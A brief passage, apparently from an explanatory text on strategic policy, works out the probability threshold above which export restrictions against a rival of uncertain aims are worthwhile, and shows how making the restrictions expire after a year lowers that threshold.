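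The threshold is higher if a measure would frighten a rival that has modest aims. If export restrictions would do an extra 10 of damage by persuading a security-seeker to arm, they would be worthwhile only above about 42%, and 33% would no longer justify them. The government could lower that threshold by making the restrictions expire after a year unless it renews them. They would then do less harm if the rival turned out to be a security-seeker, and the government would have another year of evidence before deciding whether to renew them.
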